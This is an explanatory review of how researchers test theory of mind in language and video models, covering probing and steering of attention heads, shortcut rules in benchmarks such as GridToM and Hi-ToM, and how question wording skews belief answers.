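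Matched pairs help isolate the cause of a difference in a model's activity. If activity differs between a story about a false belief in a kitchen and one about a true belief in an office, the setting could be the reason. In a GridToM pair, the map, the colours and white's route stay the same, so any difference in activity must come from the green door. But the door changes both how the scene looks and what yellow knows, which is the main reason the results are hard to interpret.

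### Reading labels from attention heads

The models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (small pieces of text or image) and process them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head updates each token with a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. Each head has its own weights, so different heads can pass on different information. LLaVA-Next-Video has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces 128 numbers per token.

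Li and colleagues gave the model a scene with a statement such as "The white agent is now in the red room". They recorded the output of every head at the last token, when the model has processed everything else. For each head they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a label from that head's output alone:

*f* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x*·θ + *b*))

Here *x* is the head's output, θ is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. The result *f* is the estimated probability that the label is "true". Training adjusts θ and *b* to bring *f* close to 1 for samples labelled "true" and close to 0 for the rest. The researchers trained on three-quarters of the 148 pairs they had kept out of the main test and used the remaining quarter for checking. Random guessing would be right half the time.

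Many heads from the middle layers to the last allowed accurate classification, but heads in the earliest layers did not. In LLaVA, the output of head 15 in layer 28 formed four separate clusters, one for each combination of scene type (true or false belief) and label. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the beliefs of other agents.

Whether it does depends on what the labels stand for. One might expect the probe to compare the open-door scene with the closed-door scene, but for first-order beliefs the samples contrast something else:

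| Scene | Sample labelled "true" | Sample labelled "false" | What a probe could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | Full video with a correct statement | Full video with an incorrect statement | Whether the statement fits the video |
| Door closed | Yellow's own video, with everything beyond the door masked, and matching text | Full video from the omniscient view | Whether part of the board is masked |

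In the closed-door row, the two inputs look different, so a probe can tell them apart without any information about yellow's belief. In the open-door row, yellow's belief matches reality, so a probe that detects correct statements about the scene will work just as well. For second-order beliefs, the researchers contrasted only correct and incorrect statements. This removes the masking problem, but a probe could still succeed by detecting correct statements about the scene.

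They repeated the probing on belief questions from *MMToM-QA*, the simulated household test, and again found heads that separated the labels. That test has no matched videos, so they selected and arranged samples by hand. Because they could build contrasting samples only in text, they did not go on to alter the model's activity on this test.

### Adding a direction while the model answers

A classifier may be able to read information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues tested this by steering the model, which means changing its activity while it answers and seeing whether the answer changes. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, selected the best *K*, and added a vector to the output of each one:

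*T*ₗ₊₁ = *T*ₗ + Σₕ (*A*ₗₕ + α σₗₕ θₗₕ) *W*ₗ

*T*ₗ is the activity entering layer *l*, and *T*ₗ₊₁ is the activity passed to the next layer. *A*ₗₕ is the ordinary output of head *h* in that layer, and Σₕ adds up the contributions of all the heads. *W*ₗ is a fixed matrix that converts their outputs back into the format of *T*. Steering adds the term α σₗₕ θₗₕ, which is zero for heads outside the best *K*. θₗₕ is the direction given by the probe's weights, σₗₕ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength. Steering does not change the model's weights. It worked for α between roughly −50 and 50, and beyond that range the answers deteriorated until all were invalid.

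Pair scores rose in every condition. The table gives them as percentages, before and after steering:

| | Video and text | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video, first-order | 0.8 → 22.0 | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, first-order | 23.6 → 31.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, second-order | 0.2 → 10.2 | 0.3 → 12.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, second-order | 15.4 → 24.2 | 2.1 → 19.5 |

These scores are still far below those of people, who got between 81.0% and 99.8% in the same conditions. LLaVA's 22.0% is also below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each scene. LLaVA originally gave the same answer to both scenes in nearly every pair, so anything that made its answers more variable, including random interference, would have raised its pair score towards 25%.

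Random interference should raise the share of pairs with both answers wrong as much as the share with both right. If every answer named one of the two rooms, the published figures imply these shares:

| First-order questions | Before: both right / both wrong | After: both right / both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, video and text | 0.8 / 4.8 | 22.0 / 6.6 |
| LLaVA, video only | 0.4 / 1.4 | 16.4 / 10.8 |
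| Qwen2-VL, video only | 5.2 / 4.4 | 18.6 / 12.6 |

With video and text, steering made LLaVA's answers depend on the door, mostly in the right direction. This is the study's best evidence that the probe directions affect how the model uses information about the scene. With video alone, much of the gain seems to come from LLaVA varying its answers more, since the share of pairs with both answers wrong also rose sharply.

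This check isn't possible for Qwen2-VL's result with video and text because the published numbers conflict. After steering, the model reportedly got 60.4% of true-belief scenes and 97.4% of false-belief scenes right. At most 42.2% of pairs could then contain an error, so the pair score should be at least 57.8%, but the paper gives 31.2%. The figures may come from runs with different settings. Until the conflict is resolved, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

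Li and colleagues also steered the models towards the omniscient view. As they had expected, this helped less than steering towards the protagonist's view, which is the view the questions ask about. The comparison shows that the choice of direction matters, but measuring how much of the gain any disturbance of the same size would produce requires steering in random directions.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, had made that comparison with a very similar method on written stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers steered a small language model, Mistral-7B, in several directions and measured how often it answered both versions correctly:

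| Direction added | Pair score |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Random | 32% |
| "True according to Noor" | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 41% |
| "True according to Noor but false in fact" | 58% |

The direction that worked contrasted Noor's belief with the facts. The direction for her belief alone did not help, and random directions had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model's activity does not explain the 58%.

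The same combined direction was much less useful in another model, DeepSeek-7B. Steering with it raised the model's score on false-belief stories from 47% to 74% but lowered its score on true-belief stories from 73% to 63%. The pair score rose only from 37% to 38%, while a random direction gave 40%. Steering had mainly made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs, whether or not the character had seen the swap.

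### Steering with video alone

GridToM's text describes what each agent can see, so part of the steering effect may depend on that text. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu and colleagues dropped the descriptions and moved from grids to *EgoToM*, the test that uses footage from wearable cameras. The model receives 24 frames and a multiple-choice question about the wearer's goal, belief or next action.

Their method, VisionToM, adds two vectors to selected heads. To find the vector for visual attention, the researchers made small changes to the video frames, calculated to make the model answer wrongly, and compared its activity on the original and altered frames. For the reasoning vector, they kept the video fixed and compared activity on correct and incorrect answers. The wrong answers varied too much for a single average direction, so the researchers grouped these answers into clusters and trained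 a small network to find a correction for each cluster. They used 30% of the questions to find the vectors and the other 70% for testing.

| Accuracy before → after steering (%) | Goal | Belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 61.5 → 74.5 | 38.9 → 45.3 | 24.0 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 → 88.9 | 35.6 → 42.0 | 31.1 → 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0 → 91.5 | 43.6 → 59.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
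| People, shown the last 30 seconds | 88 | 72 | 78 |

The controls are stronger than those in GridToM. Even the best random directions changed belief accuracy by no more than half a point. Reversing the vectors lowered belief accuracy in all three models, to 20.6% for LLaVA. The largest model gained the most, so the method helps more than just weak models, although performance on beliefs and actions remained below human level.

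It is less clear that the vectors concern beliefs. In the two smaller models, the visual vector alone barely changed belief accuracy, while the reasoning vector alone produced most or all of the gain. Because the reasoning vector comes from a contrast between correct and incorrect answers, it could carry a general signal that an answer fits the video, which would help with almost any question.

Liu and colleagues tested for dataset-specific shortcuts by applying the vectors they found on *EgoToM* to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on *MMToM-QA*. The model's accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%, compared with 70.7% using vectors found on *MMToM-QA* itself. This transfer is evidence against such shortcuts, but a general signal that an answer fits would transfer too. Steering the model on ordinary questions about the same videos, such as which object the wearer is holding, would test this directly.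 If those answers improved just as much, the gain would have little to do with theory of mind.

### What a readable label may stand for

A door's state is easy to read from a model's activity. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a text grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, their probes identified with 100% accuracy whether the door was open, even in states missing from the probes' training data. A probe that separates GridToM's open-door and closed-door scenes might therefore be detecting only the door's state.

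New scenes could separate the two explanations. In one, yellow could leave the green door open while white moves to the purple room and close it afterwards, so the video ends with a closed door and a true belief. In another, yellow could open the door only after white has disappeared into the purple room, so the video ends with an open door and a false belief. Testing a probe trained on the original scenes on these new ones would show whether it follows the door or what yellow saw.

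Wording is another possible cue, since GridToM's captions state whether yellow can see outside. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) illustrates some standard checks on five language models:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researchers trained probes on randomly reassigned labels. These stayed near chance, so the original probes were not simply fitting noise.
- **A words-only classifier.** This received word frequencies from the text and none of the model's activity. The real probes beat it in most layers for three of the five models.
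- **New kinds of scenario.** For one dataset, the researchers tested each probe on a type of situation that was absent from its training data.

Shuffling labels would not show whether the probe had been using the door or the belief. It breaks the link between activity and both of them, so accuracy would fall to chance in either case.

Varying the wording is more informative. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model detects that it is being evaluated. He kept the tasks the same and changed only the text around them. When the wording was the same, directions from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Belief probes may be more stable, but GridToM's captions all follow one template, so its directions could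 depend heavily on that template.

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) extended GridToM's method to a new grid world in which agents hold levers to open gates for a traveller. They added scenes in which the traveller never crosses but each agent's field of view stays the same. Without these scenes, a model could classify an agent as having seen the crossing merely because a crossing took place. Their probes predicted the belief label with 78% to 94% accuracy, which fell to chance when the labels were shuffled.

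The models' answers were much less accurate than the probes. InternVL2.5's probe was right 93.3% of the time, but when the crossing took place out of an agent's view, the model correctly answered only 2.0% of questions about whether the agent had seen it. The model may contain the right information but fail to use it in its answers, or the probe may be detecting something that correlates with belief but is of no use for answering. Either explanation is consistent with the probe's high accuracy.

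### Whether the direction is specific to belief

Successful steering shows that the added vector is connected with the model's answer, but not that it concerns belief, because changing one part of a model's activity can affect many others. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered the language model Gemma-3-4B on stories like Noor's and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed that signals for perceiving and valuing emotions rose, while those for questioning fell. Chulo and Joshi infer that emotional understanding produced the improvement, but the changes occurred together, so the emotional signals could also be a side effect.

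Steering may instead change which location the model has stored, regardless of whom the question is about. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied a small part of the model's activity from one item into another. Copying the part that stores a colour changed the answer about the real cup nearly as strongly as the answer about Anna's belief. A different part, active when the model processes the question, determined whether the answer came from Anna's belief or from reality. Copying that part switched the answer between belief and reality without carrying over the colour from the other item.

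The same check would be easy to run in GridToM. While steering the model, a tester could ask both where yellow thinks white is and where white really is. A vector that isolates yellow's belief should change the first answer but not the second.

Even a vector that passes this check may represent something broader than belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares how the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles three kinds of outdated information. In the belief version, the only one that involves a mind, Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves before its owner drives it to another. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the third version, a short Python program copies a list and then changes the original, and the question is what the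 copy contains.

Largely the same heads affected the answers to questions about beliefs, photographs and Python code. The researchers then steered 22 of these heads and measured how much the model's preference between the two possible answers changed, compared with steering in random directions of the same size. On belief questions, a direction taken from the belief stories shifted the preference by 20.9 points on the model's internal scale, one from photographs by 23.2, and one from Python code by 15.6. The overlap was incomplete, since belief directions had only 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code direction's effect on code questions.

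Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model detects when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world, whether or not the representation belongs to a person. Anyone who reasons about false beliefs has to make the same distinction, so this is not a trivial shortcut. But their conclusion means that Li and colleagues cannot show a mechanism specific to minds just by steering a belief answer with a belief-derived direction. Li and colleagues could test for such a mechanism by adding a snapshot of the grid from before white moved, asking the model which room the snapshot shows white in, and checking whether the GridToM vector affects that answer too.

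A signal for outdated information also doesn't identify who holds that information. The stories in Sahin and colleagues' study involve one relevant belief and two possible answers, so the model never has to track two people with different false beliefs. A grid could require this by having the yellow and white agents each miss a different move of the same ball. Both agents would then be wrong about where the ball is, but they would believe it is in different rooms. A vector that only favoured old information over new could not select the right room for each agent.

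## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning about belief

Most testers have only a model's answers from which to judge whether it reasons about belief. This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the ability being tested. For that paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 tests for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these tests offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly half of the papers that defined the ability they measured used a contested definition.

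A system may pass a test without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe such a system as right or wrong "for the wrong reasons".

### A rule that needs only the door

In every GridToM scene, white moves from one room to another while yellow is in a third. The accompanying text states whether the green door is open and, if it is closed, adds that yellow "cannot see anything" outside. A two-line program can use this to answer the first-order question of where yellow believes white is:

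- If the green door is closed, name the first room white entered.
- If the green door is open, name the last room white entered.

This two-line program answers every first-order question of this form correctly, in both the true-belief and the false-belief version, so its pair score is 100%. But it keeps no record of what yellow has seen, and it would give the same answers if yellow were an inanimate object.

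In the first-order examples that Li and colleagues print, the answer options appear in the order in which white visits the rooms. If the whole dataset follows this order, a program could use an even simpler rule, ignoring the rooms and picking the first option whenever the text contains the word "cannot". The second-order questions have a similar weakness. Except in the printed examples with swapped labels, the right answer is the last room if white saw the green door open and the first room if white saw it closed.

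Only the door differs within a matched pair, so the pairs can detect a system that ignores the door, such as one that always names the old room, but not one that uses only the door. Doubao's text model answered all 1,000 first-order questions correctly, but it could have done so either by working out what yellow saw or by following the door rule. GPT-4o's low pair scores are easier to interpret, since it did not follow even the door rule.

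The rule would fail on a slightly longer scene. Suppose white goes from the red room to the purple room while yellow watches through the open door. Yellow then closes the door, and white goes back to the red room. Yellow should believe that white is in the purple room, but the first and last rooms white entered are both red, so both lines of the program give the wrong answer. A system could still pass by naming the room white was in when the door closed, but this rule is much closer to the belief update that produces the answer key, because that room is also where yellow last saw white.

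### Searching for shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched for rules of this kind in eight theory-of-mind datasets, none of them set in grids. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a small sample of questions with their answers, balanced across types of question, orders of belief and right answers.
2. Ask a language model to suggest simple rules that might produce the right answers, such as choosing the last place mentioned.
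3. Write each rule as a short program and run it on questions outside the sample.
4. Count the rule as a plausible shortcut if it beats both random guessing and always giving the commonest answer by at least 20 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant.

They repeated this three times for each dataset. A separate check measured how well surface features, such as an option's length or its word overlap with the story, predict which option is correct.

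Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. The most extreme case was Hi-ToM, which has questions such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" A program can answer by naming the place where the beans were when Nathan, the outermost agent, left. This rule ignores Emma and Jack, but it was right 95% of the time overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
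|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost agent left | 95% (99% on third- and fourth-order questions) |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room in the story | 98% |
| ExploreToM | For questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |
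| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% |

The FANToM rule is a shortcut because a system can apply it without reading the conversation. The two ToMi rules do not belong in this list of shortcuts, because a careful reader would use the same method. "Where is the apple really?" is a reality question, so the last container is the correct answer.

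A model may not use a shortcut even when a dataset contains one. On the datasets with shortcuts, the shortcut rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o, which had not been trained on those datasets, so GPT-4o cannot have been following the rules consistently. Zhong and colleagues object mainly to training on such datasets and accept that the datasets may still be suitable for evaluation.

Their training experiment illustrates the danger. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) answered 49.5% of ExploreToM questions correctly before training on that dataset and at least 93% afterwards, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to below 33%. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so the fall does not reliably measure lost reasoning ability, but it shows that what the model learned from ExploreToM did not help on a similar set of stories. Language models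 used as graders also rated the model's written reasoning lower after training than before.

Training and evaluation are hard to keep separate for commercial models. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the questions it failed. They compare it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. If someone adds each product the program misses, its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply. New scenes from a grid generator would not solve this if a model had learned the door rule from old ones, because the rule works on every scene the generator can make.

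GridToM's first-order text questions would count as prone to shortcuts by this audit's standard, since the door rule scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. Zhong and colleagues consider belief questions especially prone to shortcuts because a system can often answer them by "pure state tracking", whereas questions about intention require further inference. However, they compare whole datasets, which differ in many other ways. Half of the questions in *MMToM-QA*, one of the four datasets without shortcuts, are about beliefs, so belief questions don't always have a shortcut. Simple stories about who saw an object move do seem to make one likely.

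### Whether tracking is itself a shortcut

Zhong and colleagues treat tracking as falling short of genuine theory of mind. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that most tests of belief are really logic problems. They divide theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether to consider someone else's mental states, and how many levels of belief to consider, and then works out what those states are. When a system is asked where yellow believes white is, the first step is already done, because the question mentions both the belief and its owner.

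To support this, Wagner and colleagues asked models which order of belief each question in Hi-ToM and FANToM required. GPT-3.5 did poorly, GPT-4o-mini did well and GPT-4o was almost perfect, so GPT-4o's difficulty with these datasets must lie mainly in working out the beliefs. In ordinary life, people have to judge for themselves whether a situation calls for theory of mind. They may miss a deception if they consider others' beliefs too little, or suspect harm where there is none if they consider them too much.

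There is also a good case for counting tracking as belief reasoning. In a grid, yellow's belief about white's location depends on what yellow saw and remembers. A system that keeps this information separate from white's actual location has done what the Sally-Anne task was designed to detect. The program that produces GridToM's answer key does the same thing, so if tracking were a shortcut, the answer key would rest on a shortcut too. A problem can also be about belief even if it has a logical solution.

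Part of this dispute comes from using the word "shortcut" for two things. The door rule is a shortcut because it replaces tracking with a cue that happens to go with it. The rule fails if white moves again after the door closes, if a wall rather than a door blocks yellow's view, or if someone tells yellow where white went. A system that tracks what yellow has seen can handle the first two changes, and one that also tracks what yellow has heard can handle all three. The Hi-ToM rule is a shortcut for the same reason, since it works only when the beliefs of the people it ignores make no difference.

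The rest of the dispute is about what else a belief involves. People use beliefs together with desires to explain and predict what someone does. Knowing that yellow last saw white in the red room is not enough to predict where yellow will go, because yellow might want to find white or avoid it. On this view, tracking what an agent has seen is part of reasoning about belief but not all of it, and a system that earned a perfect GridToM score by tracking would have shown only that part.

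### Wrong answers that are not about belief

The opposite error occurs when a system that could otherwise have answered correctly fails at an auxiliary task, such as reading the board or replying in the required form. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these tasks separately. They found that 21.1% of the tests in their review required a structured output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

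GridToM's three simpler questions about each scene are a partial check of this kind. GPT-4o's score of 75.9% suggests that it misread about a quarter of what it was asked about, but the true figure may be lower. One question is which room white walked into, although white walks into two rooms in every scene and the answer key accepts only the first. If a model receives frames from the whole video, the second room is also a reasonable answer to the question as worded. A model that always answered with the second room would lose a third of its marks without misreading anything.

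DeepSeek-VL2-small's score of 5.9% is even harder to interpret, because 89.9% of its replies were invalid. About 58% of its valid replies were correct. On the first-order belief questions, with the same video and text, the model averaged 56% over the two kinds of scene, so at least 56% of those replies were valid. The model could evidently give a usable answer when it had two rooms to choose from, so its very low score on the scene questions is mostly a failure to answer in the expected form. Li and colleagues report the invalid replies, but they also describe the spread of scores across models as a difference in reasoning or "belief assessment capabilities", which these questions cannot measure.

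None of the three scene questions covers whether the green door was open when white left the red room or where white was at the end, the facts that matter most for the belief question. A model could answer all three correctly and still miss whether the door was open, particularly when given only seven frames of the video.

GridToM also requires test-takers to apply unusual rules of sight. These rules probably caused most of the mistakes people made on the video-only true-belief scenes, even though people understand beliefs, and a model can fail for the same reason.

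Changing a test to block shortcuts can make it depend on other abilities too. Hu and colleagues discuss a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Language models correctly predicted that she would believe the label, but they still predicted that she would expect chocolate when the bag was transparent. Ullman, one of the three authors, had used such changes in 2023 to challenge claims that models reason about belief. The later paper is more cautious, because a model might fail by not applying what it has learned about transparency, which is a problem with physical reasoning. In an experiment after that, people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, although models did worse still.

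### Why models fail true-belief questions

GPT-4o's failures on GridToM's true-belief questions may come from misreading the scene or from having learned to expect questions about someone's belief to involve a mistake. Li and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that models overlook the open door because they rely too heavily on patterns from false-belief stories.

GPT-4o also failed most of these questions when it had only the text, which states what yellow can see, so misreading the picture cannot fully explain the errors. The model either did not use the information about what yellow can see or gave it less weight than something else.

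A correct answer may depend on the wording of the question rather than on reasoning about belief. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 openly available models on 192 short stories, made from 12 plots with 16 versions each. A character either saw an object move or was absent, and the final sentence mentioned either a thought ("X thinks the book is in the ...") or an action ("X goes to get the book from the ..."). The versions also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two locations, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the first or last one mentioned.

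The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations as the next word, and counted the more probable location as its answer. The model therefore did not have to write an answer in a particular format.

The word "thinks" made models more accurate on questions about false beliefs and less accurate on questions about true ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at the end of pre-training, when the models had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

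| Model size | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion model did very well on false-belief stories but much worse than guessing on the matching true-belief stories. Testing it only on the false-belief stories would therefore suggest that it had nearly mastered the task. The two largest models had lower average accuracy over the two kinds of story with "thinks" than with "goes". The 32-billion model averaged 67% with "thinks" and 79% with "goes".

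Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain the effect by how people use the verb "thinks". A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex "knows" it. Saying that Alex "thinks" so suggests that the speaker is unsure or disagrees. People therefore tend to write "thinks" where a belief differs from reality, and a model may learn to associate the word with false beliefs. Schidelko and Rakoczy's explanation of children's errors is similar, because it also relies on the oddness of asking about a belief that everyone shares. Adults also found the true-belief stories slightly harder, though the difference was much smaller than in the models.

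The researchers checked that the stories were absent from OLMo 2's training data, so the model had not memorised them. The data presumably still included many similar stories. The effect appeared during pre-training. Across the wider group of models, training to follow instructions reduced it somewhat, and further training for reasoning strengthened it. The result for reasoning training needs caution because the researchers scored the word straight after the story, so the models could not reason step by step before answering.

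They also steered the instruction-trained version of the 7-billion model. To find a direction for "thinks", they subtracted the model's activity on the "goes" versions from its activity on the "thinks" versions, always leaving out the plot they were about to test. Adding this direction to "goes" stories improved the false-belief answers and worsened the true-belief ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the reverse effect. The wording therefore influences the answer through activity that can be identified and altered. They left it to future work to check whether the same direction also disturbs answers to plain factual questions.

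GridToM's first-order question is which room yellow "believes" white should be in. Like "think", "believe" leaves open whether the belief is true, so it may have the same effect, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not test it. The verb also cannot fully explain the models' answers, because GPT-4o mostly named the new room when it had only the video, even though the question still contained "believe". Doubao's text model made no mistakes with the same verb in the question.

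The wording of the text around the question may also hint at the answer. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect writers to mention only what is relevant. Someone watching a scene can ignore an open door, but a sentence about the door suggests that it will be important. In their example, a hard drive contains audio files "yet, confusingly", has a label for video files. Those two words lead the reader to expect that a character will make a mistake, even if her boss then tells her to ignore the label. GridToM's captions are more neutral, but they repeatedly mention what yellow can or cannot see, as a story about a mistaken person would.

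Asking GPT-4o whether yellow saw white leave could help separate these explanations. If it answers no, it has misread the scene. If it answers yes but still names the old room, its expectation about belief questions is the more likely cause. Asking where yellow would go to find white would then show how much that expectation depends on the word "believe".

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

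Better questions would make a correct answer more informative, but researchers would still disagree about what the answer has to show. Hu and colleagues trace much of the conflict over theory of mind in language models to two meanings of "having" it. Suppose a person sees an action *A* and uses a method *f* to infer a mental state *M*, while a model is given the same action and uses a method *f′* to infer *M′*. "Having" theory of mind can mean matching human behaviour (*M* = *M′*) or matching human computation (*f* = *f′*).

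They illustrate the difference with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its own head after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would not make the test useless for children. Similarly, the two-line door program can pass GridToM without reasoning about belief, but that does not make GridToM useless for testing other systems.

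Most evidence for theory of mind in language models consists of human-like answers, while most evidence against it consists of failures on altered questions, which researchers take as a sign of a different computation. Hu and colleagues think both findings can be true. They prefer tests of computation because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody can test multiplication by listing every product. One of their examples is AGENT, a set of animated scenes. A system might be trained on scenes in which a character crosses a pit by a bridge instead of walking round it, then tested on a character who can go through a hole in a barrier. The test scene looks different but relies on the same principle that people avoid needless effort.

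Psychologists disagree about what *f* is, which is a difficulty for this approach. People may have a theory of how mental states cause actions and reason backwards from the actions. They may imagine what they would do in the other person's place. Or they may sometimes infer a mental state directly from visible features, which is similar to using a rule. A model that fails to match one account might match another.

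Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid the problem by asking whether a model has any stable theory of how mental states cause behaviour, even one that is not human-like. The theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence) and apply in different settings (abstractness). It should also be consistent, so that predicting actions from mental states agrees with inferring mental states from actions.

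In the first setting, a person stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what the person believes is in each container and which fruit they like, and GPT-4o predicts which container they will open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and costs together than with versions that left any of these out. This is modest evidence of coherence, because always predicting the nearby box would have been right in 85% of cases.

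The second setting has the same logical structure. A person at a film festival can watch a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes, and has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination corresponds to one in the fruit setting, so a model that applied one theory to both should make corresponding predictions. The correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings were:

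| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

GPT-4o also failed the consistency test. The researchers took the beliefs or desires it had inferred from an action, put them back into the original question, and checked whether the model would predict that action. In both settings, it did so less reliably than a system with a single theory should.

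A perfect correlation may be too much to expect, because someone with a single, consistent theory could reasonably weigh waiting 85 minutes longer for a film differently from walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately did not use people's answers as the standard, so they give no human correlations for comparison. The difference between waiting and walking does not explain the model's inconsistency within each setting, which makes that the more damaging result. The study covers only one May 2024 version of one model, so its evidence does not fully support its doubts about language models in general.

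GPT-4o's belief inferences correlated fairly well across the two settings, but its desire inferences hardly correlated at all. GridToM tests only belief inference, so a model could do well on it without the connected theory that Muchovej and colleagues have in mind. GridToM also has models infer beliefs only from what an agent saw, never from its actions, so it cannot test whether the two kinds of inference agree.

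### What better tests would cost

Most of these problems have a remedy, but each remedy makes a test longer, harder to interpret or applicable to fewer models.

| Change to the test | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let white move several times, and vary when the door closes | The door rule | Longer scenes, which demand more memory and more frames of video |
| Block yellow's view with walls or distance as well as doors | Rules that use a single cue | More rules of sight to explain, and more ways to misunderstand them |
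| Remove the sentences about what yellow can see | Text that does the perspective-taking for the model | Failures may come from misreading the board |
| Ask separately about the door, white's final room and whether yellow saw the move | Wrong answers that are not about belief | More questions, which need separate sessions so that they do not give hints |
| Ask both what yellow believes and where yellow will look | Expectations tied to "believe" or "think" | The second question also requires an assumption about what yellow wants |
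| Compare the probabilities of the two answers | Invalid replies | Requires access to the probabilities, and allows no reasoning before the answer |
| Run simple rules on the questions before publishing them | Shortcuts in general | Finds only the rules that someone, or some model, thinks of |

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the last row, and they also tried a check that does not depend on guessing the rule. They had GPT-5 make small changes to stories so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On the OpenToM stories, a model trained on questions and answers alone fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. A model trained with rewards for reaching the right answer after written reasoning fell only from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the researchers found that most of its remaining errors came from rewrites that had left the right answer unclear. A grid generator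 largely avoids this problem because it can recompute the answer after every change. However, it has to change more than the door, because GridToM's matched pairs are already rewrites of this kind and the door rule answers them all correctly.

Testers can use the subtasks to filter the scores, counting only the scenes in which a model correctly reports the door and yellow's view. This removes many irrelevant failures, but each model is then scored on a different set of scenes, probably with a larger share of easy ones. Reporting the scores with and without the filter would show how much difference it makes.

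To keep developers from training away a model's failures, Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that do not change and that anyone can examine. Researchers can then repeat the results and, where the training data is public, search it, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with OLMo 2. However, this excludes the strongest commercial models from the comparison.

How much to simplify a test depends on its purpose. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer whose product could cause emotional or physical harm may want the hardest possible test, with every distraction left in, because a failure would matter whatever its cause. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model reasons about belief needs a simple scene, with separate checks on everything else the model has to do.

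## Whether grid results carry over to richer scenes and to action

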